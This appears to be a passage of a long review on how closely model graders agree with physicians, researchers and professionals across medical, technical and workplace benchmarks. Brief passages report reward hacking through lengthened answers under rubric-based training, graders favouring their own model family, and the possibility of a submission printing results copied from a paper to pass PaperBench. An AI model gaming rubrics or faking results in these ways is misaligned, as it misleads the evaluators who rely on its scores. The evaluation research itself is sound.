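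Hisada and colleagues also ran a small check in English, on 412 items from OpenAI's original validation set that came from the same conversations. These items had no settled marks to compare against. Agreement was only 0.667 to 0.674 for the graders, compared with 0.728 between physicians.

Every grader was stricter than the physicians, as GPT-5 was in Ren's test. On HealthBench's scale, where a perfect response scores 1, the graders scored conversations 0.05 to 0.22 lower on average than the physicians did. GPT-6.1-Sol, one of the strongest models in the comparison, was the strictest and agreed with the physicians least. A stronger model doesn't necessarily match physicians better, so a team that upgrades its grader needs to validate the new one.

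Over a third of the problems that the Japanese physicians corrected during quality control were faults in HealthBench's own rubrics. In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the user skip or split a dose when tired, while another took away 10 points for recommending such changes without consulting a psychiatrist. In an emergency case, a criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do while the ambulance was on its way, even though this is good advice. Another criterion read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." When criteria are faulty, a grader can agree perfectly with physicians about whether a response meets them and still produce a wrong score.

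### PanCanBench and other validations

Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, graded answers to 282 questions that patients and families had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Oncology fellows (physicians training as specialists) wrote the rubrics, which have 3,130 criteria in total. To validate GPT-5 as the grader, two fellows independently marked 424 criteria on 40 questions set aside for the purpose. The fellows' kappa with each other was 0.518, and GPT-5's average kappa with them was 0.528. F1 was higher between the fellows (0.855) than for GPT-5 (0.838). Neither difference means much. With 424 marks, a kappa near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way.

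The F1 figures are much higher than HealthBench's 0.709, but they are probably a different measure. By the conversion above, a kappa of 0.518 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.76, so the reported 0.855 is presumably the F1 for "met" criteria alone, which is higher because most criteria are met. By kappa, GPT-5 agrees with the fellows only somewhat better than GPT-4.1 agrees with HealthBench's physicians.

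Zhao and colleagues were also concerned about errors that no criterion mentions, such as Llama-3.1-8B's description of the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, check each factual claim, and counted an error only when both models marked the claim wrong. On 100 responses that people had reviewed by hand, the false-positive rate was 5.8% and the false-negative rate was 3.2%. These rates are consistent with 4 false alarms among 69 sound responses and 1 miss among 31 faulty ones, which would mean the false-negative rate reflects a single response. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of the 22 graded models, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than other GPT-family models. Its rubric score would not reveal this higher error rate even if GPT-5 marked every criterion just as the fellows would.

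GPT-5 also wrote rubrics from the same guidelines and sample responses that the fellows had used. With these rubrics, scores were 17.9 points higher on average, although the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. A grader validated on physicians' rubrics can therefore give much higher scores when a model writes the rubric.

Two more studies compare scores or rankings instead of single marks. MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks that Bedi and colleagues published in 2026, uses a "jury" of several models. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the jury's intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for scores on a scale) was 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They suspect the jury's figure is higher because the models are more consistent, not because they judge better.

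*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by OpenAI's o3 for the same patient encounters. It used each rubric to rank notes from an AI documentation tool and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the first four experiments, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. In the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with clinicians' at least as well as clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This change came more from a fall in agreement between clinicians than from a small rise in o3's agreement with them. By then most of the notes were good, so they differed less in quality.

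The table collects the figures that have an expert-expert comparison.

| Study | What experts judged | Expert with expert | Grader or model rubric with expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | 34 shared criteria, 60,896 marks | Macro-F1 0.57–0.73 by theme | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 424 criteria, two oncology fellows | Kappa 0.518 | 0.528 (GPT-5) |
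| Hisada and colleagues, Japanese | 997 criteria, disagreements settled | Kappa 0.51 | 0.59–0.70 (nine graders) |
| Hisada and colleagues, English | 412 items, 852 marks | Macro-F1 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| MedHELM, from Borgohain and Mariathas | Scores on a scale | Intraclass correlation 0.43 | 0.47 (jury of models) |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, experiments 1–4 | Rankings of clinical notes | Tau 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 (rubrics by o3) |
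| The same, experiments 5–7 | Rankings of clinical notes | Tau 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 (rubrics by o3) |

Another approach is to train the grader on physicians' marks. For *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese cases, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in this way and tested it on 11 models whose answers it had not seen in training. They still chose GPT-5.1 as their main grader, partly because they didn't want to rely on a grader trained for their own benchmark and partly because GPT-5.1 passes fewer criteria, which keeps the scores conservative. Physicians' own written answers met only 34% of the criteria when other physicians marked them, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is worse than a physician's.

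### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed in HealthBench. A physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Differences between medical specialties were small. Among the types of criterion, physicians disagreed most about whether the response should have asked for more information (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%), and least about how it expressed uncertainty (19.2%).

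HealthBench tags some conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of items when the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Evaluators could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing clearer cases, although the tags explain only about 3% of the variation.

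Disagreement between physicians limits a grader's score, because the grader cannot match both when they split. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's 0.709 probably reflects this limit more than a weakness of the model, but the limit is quite a bit higher than 0.709. Suppose again that every item has two physicians. A grader that matched them on every item where they agreed, and answered "met" whenever they split, would have a macro-F1 of about 0.80 against the individual physicians. Answering "not met" on the split items would raise that to 0.86. GPT-4.1 must therefore be making a good number of mistakes on items where the physicians agree.

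Ren's figures show that other graders' agreement with physicians on disputed items also hides errors on clear ones. GPT-OSS-120B gave the wrong mark on 18% of the items where physicians agreed. If physicians split on 22.5% of items in Ren's sample too, this grader would match a single physician about 75% of the time, only three percentage points less than another physician would. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern.

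Even where two physicians agree, a third would disagree with them on some items, so the grader's 18% error rate on these items is not as bad as it looks. About 6% of HealthBench's items were rated by three or more physicians, which is enough to estimate how often the third disagrees. That rate would be a better comparison for a grader than the agreement between two physicians on all items.

### Answer length

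Longer answers tend to score higher on medical rubrics, largely because they have more chances to meet the criteria and rubrics rarely deduct points for unnecessary length. In HealthBench, 39% of criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern communication quality, according to Inspect Evals. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 70% of criteria describe content that a response should include.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked models during training that rewarded them for meeting rubric criteria. On HealthBench, the average response grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. In the paper's main analysis, longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to meeting those that require something to be absent. Longer responses also make more factual claims, any of which could be wrong. The paper presents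 these as correlations and does not claim that length causes the higher scores.

Length alone probably doesn't raise a score. Among three related 8-billion-parameter models in the Japanese study, the one with the longest answers (a median of 4,434 characters) scored 0.428. The other two scored almost the same, 0.296 and 0.285, although one wrote 3,246 characters and the other 1,060. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found something similar with six graders and much shorter answers. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, but a model that wrote about 520 characters per answer scored no better on average than one that wrote about 230. The graders seem to have rewarded answers for covering the rubric's criteria, as instructed.

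If that is right, physicians marking the same criteria would also favour long answers, so comparing the grader's marks with theirs would not reveal a problem. The fault is in the rubric, which doesn't penalise answers for taking longer to read. Evaluators therefore correct the score instead of changing the grader.

OpenAI's successor to the benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has such a correction. It contains 525 tasks drawn from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models, by the account in *MDIA* (2026), and its developers estimated how scores change with length by having models answer at different levels of verbosity. In its simplest form, a length adjustment is

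$$S_{\text{adj}} = S_{\text{raw}} - \beta\,(L - L_0)$$

where *L* is the length of the response, *L*₀ is a reference length at which nothing changes, and *β* is the number of points that each extra character typically brings. Suppose the reference length is 2,000 characters and every 250 characters bring one point. A response of 3,000 characters with a raw score of 60 then gets 56, and one of 1,500 characters with the same raw score gets 62.

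Other evaluators have adopted this length adjustment. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports only the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports both adjusted and raw scores for its own tasks. It adjusts each response separately and keeps any response with a safety-critical error at zero, so a dangerous answer cannot earn points by being short. Adjusted scores have no upper limit, so a brief and nearly complete answer can score above 100%.

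The size of the correction depends on the model. LLMReference's HealthBench leaderboard lists a score for the GPT-5.6 preview from OpenAI's system card. The responses averaged 1,764 characters, and the adjustment raised the score from 55.6 to 57.0. A model with long answers would lose points instead. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER, trained partly on rubric rewards. The model's score on HealthBench's hard subset rose from 23.8 to 51.5, the highest among the models NAVER compared, but NAVER reports these scores without the adjustment. Training on rubric rewards tends to lengthen answers, so some of the gain could disappear after adjustment.

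The adjustment is also fairly crude, because it subtracts the same amount for 500 characters of repetition as for 500 characters that explain when to stop a drug. Ideally, physicians would judge whether the added text was worth reading, but that would use the expert time that the grader was supposed to save.

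## How closely do they match researchers on replication and technical questions?

Technical questions usually have more definite answers than medical ones, so experts agree more often, and a grader that is less accurate than they are is easier to spot. Graders are most accurate when they have a correct answer to compare with. They are less accurate at deciding whether code implements a method, and there is very little evidence on whether they can judge new research.

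### Questions with a known answer

In *QUARCH*, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote and collected 2,671 questions on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. A program can mark the 1,547 multiple-choice questions. The other 1,124 need a written answer, for example on whether a piece of code leaks information through its running time. The grader decides whether a written answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

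To validate the grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, Prakash and colleagues drew 100 written-answer questions at random and collected answers from ten models. Some models couldn't process images and skipped the questions that had them, which left 925 responses. Eleven experts in computer architecture and hardware design marked the responses. Up to three experts marked each one, and the majority decided the verdict. Partly correct answers counted as incorrect. The table compares the experts' verdicts with the grader's.

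| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader: correct | 453 | 47 |
| Grader: incorrect | 51 | 374 |

The grader agreed with the experts on 89.4% of responses (kappa 0.79). It wrongly passed 11% of the answers that the experts rejected and wrongly failed 10% of those they accepted. These errors almost cancel, so the grader's pass rate (54.1%) is close to the experts' (54.5%). The paper's introduction gives a lower agreement rate, 85.5%, but the counts in the table support 89.4%.

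Two experts agreed on 90.9% of the 925 responses, and the other 84 needed a third opinion. Prakash and colleagues call this comparable to the grader's 89.4% agreement with the expert consensus and conclude that the grader is "eminently suitable" for the benchmark. But a consensus is easier to match than a single expert. If experts err independently and equally often, 90.9% agreement means that each is wrong about 5% of the time. Another expert of the same quality would then disagree with the consensus on about 5% of responses, roughly half the grader's 10.6%.

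This is still a good result, because the grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got only 51.8% of the harder reasoning questions right when it took the test itself. Access to the reference answer makes up for much of this missing knowledge.

Agreement is a little lower for mathematical proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested several cheap graders on 435 model-written proofs of competition problems, which experts had scored from 0 to 7. The graders' kappa with the experts on whether a proof passes was between 0.61 and 0.73. Raw agreement would mean little because the experts passed only 21.6% of the proofs. One grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was slightly stricter than the experts, with a pass rate 3 to 7 percentage points lower, depending on which model had written the proofs.

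*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing brain-imaging data, reports much higher agreement. The system's developers checked 272 of their graders' verdicts by hand and agreed with 261, for a kappa of 0.94. All 11 disagreements were small differences of degree, such as whether a claim had partial support or none. However, the developers checked each item against the verdict the grader had already recorded. People who know the grader's verdict are likely to accept it in borderline cases, so the kappa is probably higher than independent marking would have produced.

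### How PaperBench's grader treats code, runs and results

The task in PaperBench is to reproduce a machine-learning paper, and it has no single reference answer. Starace and colleagues wrote the 20 rubrics with the papers' authors and divided the 8,316 criteria into three types. The grader sees different files for each type.

| Type of criterion | Number | What the grader decides | Files it sees besides the documentation and main script |
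| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code development | 3,674 | Does the source code contain a correct implementation? | Source code |
| Execution | 4,076 | Did running the main script carry out this step? | Source code, log of the run |
| Result match | 566 | Do the results agree with the paper's? | Log of the run, output files |

For code and execution criteria, the software first keeps only source code, documentation and configuration files. The grader ranks these files by relevance only if they would leave it less than 10,000 tokens of free space.

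For results, the software keeps only the documentation and text files that are likely to contain tables, such as CSV and JSON, and only if they changed after the main script started. This excludes images, so an agent that reproduces a finding only as a plot will presumably fail the criterion.

The three types of criteria require different skills. To mark code, the grader must understand the paper's method and decide, without running anything, whether the code implements it. To mark execution, it checks the log for signs that a step took place. To mark results, it mostly compares numbers with the paper. A submission without a main script automatically gets zero on every execution and result criterion, so those marks require no judgment.

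The grader marks results without access to the source code, so it can't determine whether a matching number came from a real experiment. Running the script on a clean machine rules out result files that the agent typed in by hand, but a program could still print numbers copied from the paper. A grader marking the code criteria might detect this, but the result criterion would still pass because it is marked separately.

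### How accurate the PaperBench grader is

Starace and colleagues tested their grader on JudgeEval, a validation set of partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from its development set. Some replications were written from scratch and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. The team marked every criterion by hand and used these marks as the ground truth. The table shows each model's F1 against the hand marks, overall and by type of criterion.

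| Grader | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random marks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

They called o3-mini, their chosen grader, "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge".

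All the graders except GPT-4o-mini are least accurate on code, and GPT-4o-mini is weak on both code and execution. If these figures are macro-F1 and o3-mini passes about as many criteria as the experts do, its 0.94 on results corresponds to a kappa of 0.88, and its 0.72 on code corresponds to 0.44. On code, then, it agrees with researchers about as well as GPT-4.1 agrees with HealthBench's physicians.

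Agents earn most of their points for code, where the grader is least accurate. The grader is very accurate on results, but the agents had almost no results to mark. PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version, has only the code criteria, so its scores depend entirely on the grader's least accurate marks. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48.

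### What an F1 of 0.83 supports

JudgeEval contains many marks, but they come from only five papers. A grader that misunderstands a paper's method will probably get many related criteria wrong, so the marks within a paper are not independent. If the F1 for single papers had a standard deviation of 0.08, the average over five papers would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. JudgeEval can show that o3-mini is much better than random marking and probably better than GPT-4o-mini, but not whether it is better than o1 or how it would do on a paper from a field that JudgeEval doesn't cover.

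Starace and colleagues also don't report how often two experts agree on these criteria. Their comparison of cost and accuracy assumes that a human expert is always right. The grader's F1 of 0.83 would be a clear shortfall if two researchers scored 0.95 against each other, but nearly as good as a person if they scored only 0.85. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests agents on replicating social and behavioural science studies, gives some idea of how much people disagree about such work. Three people with research experience marked each checkpoint, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.591. PaperBench's criteria are narrower and probably easier to agree on, but experts seem unlikely to agree on all of them.

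The work in JudgeEval also differs from what agents submit. o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeEval was 0.83, so it got about 17% of the marks wrong. If it wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria in the main experiment, even an agent that had achieved nothing would score about 17%. But the weakest agent scored 2.6% overall and 5.1% on code. The automatic zeros for missing scripts may explain part of the low overall score, but they don't affect code criteria. The grader must therefore wrongly pass far less than 17% of unmet criteria on weak submissions, presumably because most of the required code is plainly missing. Its rate of false fails on agents' work is harder to infer, and its accuracy on a nearly complete replication could be quite different.

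Large differences between agents are probably real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and GPT-4o scored 4.1%, and the grader's errors would have to differ greatly between the two to produce that gap. The benchmark's comparison with humans is less certain. On three papers, the best of three attempts by people with or studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The gap is large, but people and models may write code differently, and one kind could be easier for a grader to follow. JudgeEval doesn't compare the grader's accuracy on the two kinds of code.

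An evaluator couldn't safely conclude from this grader's scores that one agent is better than another if it scored only two points higher, or that an agent has passed a fixed threshold such as 50%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is less accurate than an expert, can give different marks on repeated runs, and still needs testing against submissions designed to fool it. Evaluators who reuse the benchmark may also be using an old grader, since the example command in the Inspect Evals port still has the January 2025 version of o3-mini.

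### Research without a known answer

PaperBench's rubrics can list the methods and results that a replication should contain because the research has already been done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work for which no such list exists. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

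The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Both reviewers rejected the papers, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with 1. The same work would probably have scored much higher on a rubric that gave credit for working code and completed runs, as most of PaperBench's criteria do.

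One agent had to design an alarm for when a certain kind of prediction model becomes unreliable on new data. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "proof by example". He also recognised that the method the agent recommended instead was either identical to one from an earlier paper or a fraction of another. He agreed that the signals the agent tested don't help, because he knew this from his own work in the field.

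The other agent studied whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, objected that the agent had picked the traits by hand. He also thought the paper's main measure might be circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. He complained more broadly that the paper never showed what the approach was good for, since it did no better than an existing method in the agent's own experiments.

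Some of these objections could become general criteria, such as "the conclusions follow from the evidence" or "the method is new", but a grader would need much of the reviewers' knowledge to apply them. More specific criteria would be easier to mark, but nobody could have written one about circular word counts before the agent chose to count words. An agent that found another good answer to the question would also fail a rubric based on the original paper.

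### Model reviewers of research

Kirgis and colleagues used model reviewers to give the agents feedback, not to decide the final score. Each agent could send its draft to a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

The models' final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human ones. For example, both the human and the model reviewer of the personality paper called its traits "hand-picked". But the human reviewers made it clear which flaws were fatal, while the model reviewers listed the same flaws among many minor ones. The model verdicts were also milder, mostly "weak reject" where the humans gave a "reject" and a "strong reject". One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts.

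The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but this doesn't show that they can recognise poor research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To test a model reviewer, evaluators would also need papers that experts accept.

The human verdicts are limited too, because there were only two papers, each with one reviewer who knew that an AI had written it. Both reviewers had also spent months on the same question and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they published the reviews so that others can check them. The reviewers' objections are specific enough that bias seems unlikely to explain both rejections, but this design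 couldn't settle a closer case.

Expert reviewers often disagree about closer cases. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25% and a kappa of only about 0.33. A model reviewer could match that level of agreement and still be a poor judge of research.

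*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 directly with human experts, but on only ten pairs of reports, which AI systems had written after running their own research. Five people judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%), and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, which falls within that interval. Guessing would give 50%, so the experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. GPT-5.5 also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but random guessing would match at least eight about one time in eighteen.

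## How closely do they match professionals on workplace and agentic tasks?

Workplace tasks usually produce something other people will use, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or memo. Professionals judge its content and presentation together, so a grader must judge both. In four studies that compare graders with professionals on such work, the graders are at about the professionals' level when the professionals agree only moderately with each other, and well below it when the professionals agree closely.

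### GDPval's experimental grader

In GDPval, professionals compare a model's deliverable with a colleague's without being told which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, to make the same comparisons. It runs in an isolated environment where it can open the files and run Python. Over three runs on the dataset, it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed 70.8% of the time.

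The five-point gap matters more than it seems to, because models lose most comparisons and both figures therefore include some chance agreement. Among OpenAI's models, win rates ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. If the overall win rate were 30% and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 58%, which would put the experts about 13 points above chance and the grader about 8.

The 65.7% leaves out every comparison in which the grader's software failed. It also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not mark or was less likely to mark reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues list four limitations:

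- The grader has no internet access, so it can't mark tasks that depend on it, such as finding and downloading music.
- It can only run Python. Three software tasks needed other languages and extra downloads to test properly.
- Its speech transcription is limited, and it struggles with sounds other than voices.
- It lacks some fonts, so a document can look different to the grader than it does on a professional's computer.

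Better software could remove all four without changing the model. Until then, the grader's scores cover 208 tasks, and the missing ones are not a random sample. OpenAI offers the grader as a public service but still recommends having human experts make the comparisons, and does not consider the grader "a full substitute for industry expert graders".

### Why agreement fell on OpenAI's stronger models

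The grader agreed less with experts when it marked work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Base rates and comparisons between work of similar quality could also lower agreement.

A model's win rate affects agreement between graders because chance agreement falls as the win rate approaches one half. It is also harder for anyone to choose between deliverables of similar quality. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work.

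Both of these causes affect experts too, so they should also lower expert-expert agreement, while self-preference affects only the grader. One can separate them by looking at the gap between grader-expert and expert-expert agreement for each graded model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that this gap was smallest for models from other companies. One of these, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, more than any other model, so its contests were among the closest and base rates helped the grader least. If closer contests made the grader worse than an expert, the gap should have been at least as wide for Claude as for GPT-5.

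This points towards self-preference, but formatting could also play a part. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained black squares, apparently where an unusual character had failed to display. A grader that overlooked the squares would rate GPT-5 too highly even without favoring its own model family. But such a grader should also have underrated Claude, whose layouts the experts particularly liked.

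The agreement figures don't show whether the grader's errors favoured OpenAI, but the average signed difference between the grader and the experts for each model would. Having a second grader from another company mark the same comparisons would show whether the errors arose because the first grader is related to OpenAI's models. Hiding the models' names is not enough to prevent self-preference, because style can reveal which model wrote a response. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

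### Ranking models on GDPval's tasks

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. Models work on the tasks with a command line and a web browser, and blind pairwise comparisons of their work produce chess-style Elo ratings, according to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. In an earlier version, Gemini 3 Pro alone compared two models' work on the same task and declared a win, a loss or a tie, according to the news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. For the current version, the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a "judge panel" and fixes the rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

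On the usual Elo scale, the share of comparisons that model A should win against model B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is a model's rating and a tie counts as half a win. In the earlier version, GPT-5.2 led with 1428 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 1399. The formula turns this 29-point lead into an expected share of 54%, so the two were close to even.

In OpenAI's original GDPval scoring, a model that wins half its comparisons does about as well as an experienced professional. GDPval-AA's Elo ratings instead compare models with each other. A rating of 1600 means that a model does about as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which doesn't in itself show how either compares with a professional. The 65.7% doesn't apply to GDPval-AA either, because the judges and the pairs of deliverables are different. Artificial Analysis also lists all 220 tasks, including the 12 that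 OpenAI's grader could not handle. Whether its judges can grade those 12 depends on the tools they have.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy when the correct answers are known. But a slide deck has no single correct answer, so this result only indirectly supports GDPval-AA's way of ranking models.

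### ProfBench

In ProfBench, the grader marks text-only reports against criteria that specialists wrote. Wang and colleagues compared about 40 models' marks with the specialists' marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.792, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58 if it passed about as many criteria as the specialists did. The specialists agreed with each other far more closely, with a kappa of 0.912.

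Accuracy varied a great deal by field.

| Grader | Physics | Consulting | Finance | Chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.839 | 0.806 | 0.691 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.902 | 0.809 | 0.694 | 0.682 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.873 | 0.826 | 0.719 | 0.702 |

In physics, GPT-5 is clearly better than the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In chemistry it is less than one point better, and no grader in the study scored above 0.702. Since graders of such different strength score about the same in chemistry, whatever limits them is probably something they share. All of them see the response and the criterion but not the task, and chemistry criteria may be harder to interpret without it. Macro-F1 also falls when one mark is rare, so an uneven split between met and unmet criteria could lower every grader's score. Errors in the specialists' marks seem a less likely cause, given how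 well the specialists agreed, unless the re-marked sample contained few of the difficult criteria.

Agreement with the specialists was much closer on total scores than on individual marks. For the benchmark, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style criteria and low effort for the rest. Its total scores for three models' reports differed by 0.7 to 1.3 points from those based on the specialists' marks. They chose this combination because it performed best against those same marks, so these figures probably overstate the agreement slightly.

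The check also covers only o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose reports the specialists had marked. GPT-5 came first on the benchmark with 65.9%, compared with 61.4% for o3, but the specialists had marked none of its reports. GPT-5's 4.5-point lead over o3 is real only if the grader is about as accurate on both models' reports.

### FinResearchBench II

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable comparison with professionals. They took 104 questions that users had put to a financial research service, such as how two stocks compare, and collected a report on each from ten commercial products. Language models read the reports and wrote 14,450 criteria. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three model graders (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then marked the same sample of 4,052 criterion-report pairs.

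On average, a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of marks (kappa 0.694), more than the 81.1% on which two analysts agreed (kappa 0.622).

The paper's own counts make this lead doubtful. They show that all three analysts gave the same mark on 3,112 of the 4,052 items. If the marks were all yes or no, exactly one analyst dissented on each of the other 940, and one of the three possible pairs still agreed. Average agreement between two analysts would then be

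$$\frac{3112 + 940/3}{4052} = 84.5\%$$

That is practically the same as the 84.8% agreement between models and analysts. Missing or unclear marks might explain the paper's figure of 81.1%. The safer conclusion is that the models agreed with the analysts about as often as the analysts agreed with each other.

Luan and colleagues also report 98.67% agreement, but only on the 2,867 items where the three models were unanimous and the three analysts were too. Across all items, the models' majority matched the analysts' majority 90.4% of the time and differed on about 388 items. Only 38 of those were among the unanimous items. The other 350 were among the remaining 1,185 items, where at least one panel was divided, so the two majorities differed on roughly 30% of the divided items.

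The benchmark keeps a criterion only if the three models agree about it on all ten reports, which they do for only 3,687 of the 14,450 criteria. It then drops 1,087 of these because they don't separate the products, nearly all of them because every report met them. The remaining 2,600 are easy to mark consistently, but they may not be what an analyst would care about most. Criteria about insight gave the least stable marks when one model repeated its marking, so the selection probably removes them more often. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", but explain that this means reproducible and informative and doesn't prove each criterion correct.

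The marking is also fairly noisy. The grader marks all the criteria for a report, 139 on average, in a single call rather than one call per criterion. When the researchers repeated this three times with the same model, 91% of marks stayed the same.

### Business school cases

In the studies above, graders and experts either used the same criteria or compared whole deliverables. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), the human markers wrote their own rubrics. The benchmark has 615 questions, such as how to value a luxury carmaker at its public offering, drawn from 238 business school cases. A pipeline of language models turned the instructors' solutions into rubrics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers.

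Three people with experience grading business cases each wrote a rubric and marked the answer before seeing the automatic rubric or score. This evaluates the rubric and the grader together, which is a harder test than checking whether a grader applies a given criterion correctly. The rank correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.54.

This result comes from only ten answers, each with three human scores. If the 30 pairs of scores were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about 0.2 to 0.75. The true interval is wider because each answer appears three times. Patel and colleagues also report that 40% of the automatic scores were within ten percentage points of the human score, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human scores. With 30 pairs of each kind, those percentages amount to 12 pairs and 14 pairs, a difference easily explained by chance.

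The human markers disagreed considerably, with scores for one answer ranging from 0% to 100%. After seeing the automatic scores, they rated 96% acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the automatic score to their own or thought the two equivalent. These approvals are weaker evidence than the blind scores, because people tend to accept a reasonable verdict once they have read the argument for it.

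On average, the grader was 6.4 points more lenient than the human markers. The leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 88.4% and 87.2%, so human markers using their own rubrics might have put both in the low 80s. The 23-point improvement from GPT-4 Turbo (63.9%) to GPT-5.4 is much harder to explain by leniency, because the grader would have to be far more lenient towards the newer model.

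Patel and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini grade the answers of three models. Both graders ranked the models in the same overall order as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but on individual questions all three graders gave the same order only 35% of the time. The matching overall rankings could still reflect an error that all three graders share.

The benchmark's second measure is more sensitive to grading mistakes. It is the share of answers that meet every criterion, which was 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Questions average between 13 and 14 criteria. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of met criteria, with each error independent, it would mark about a quarter of the complete answers as incomplete.

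| Study | Measure | Expert with expert | Grader with expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
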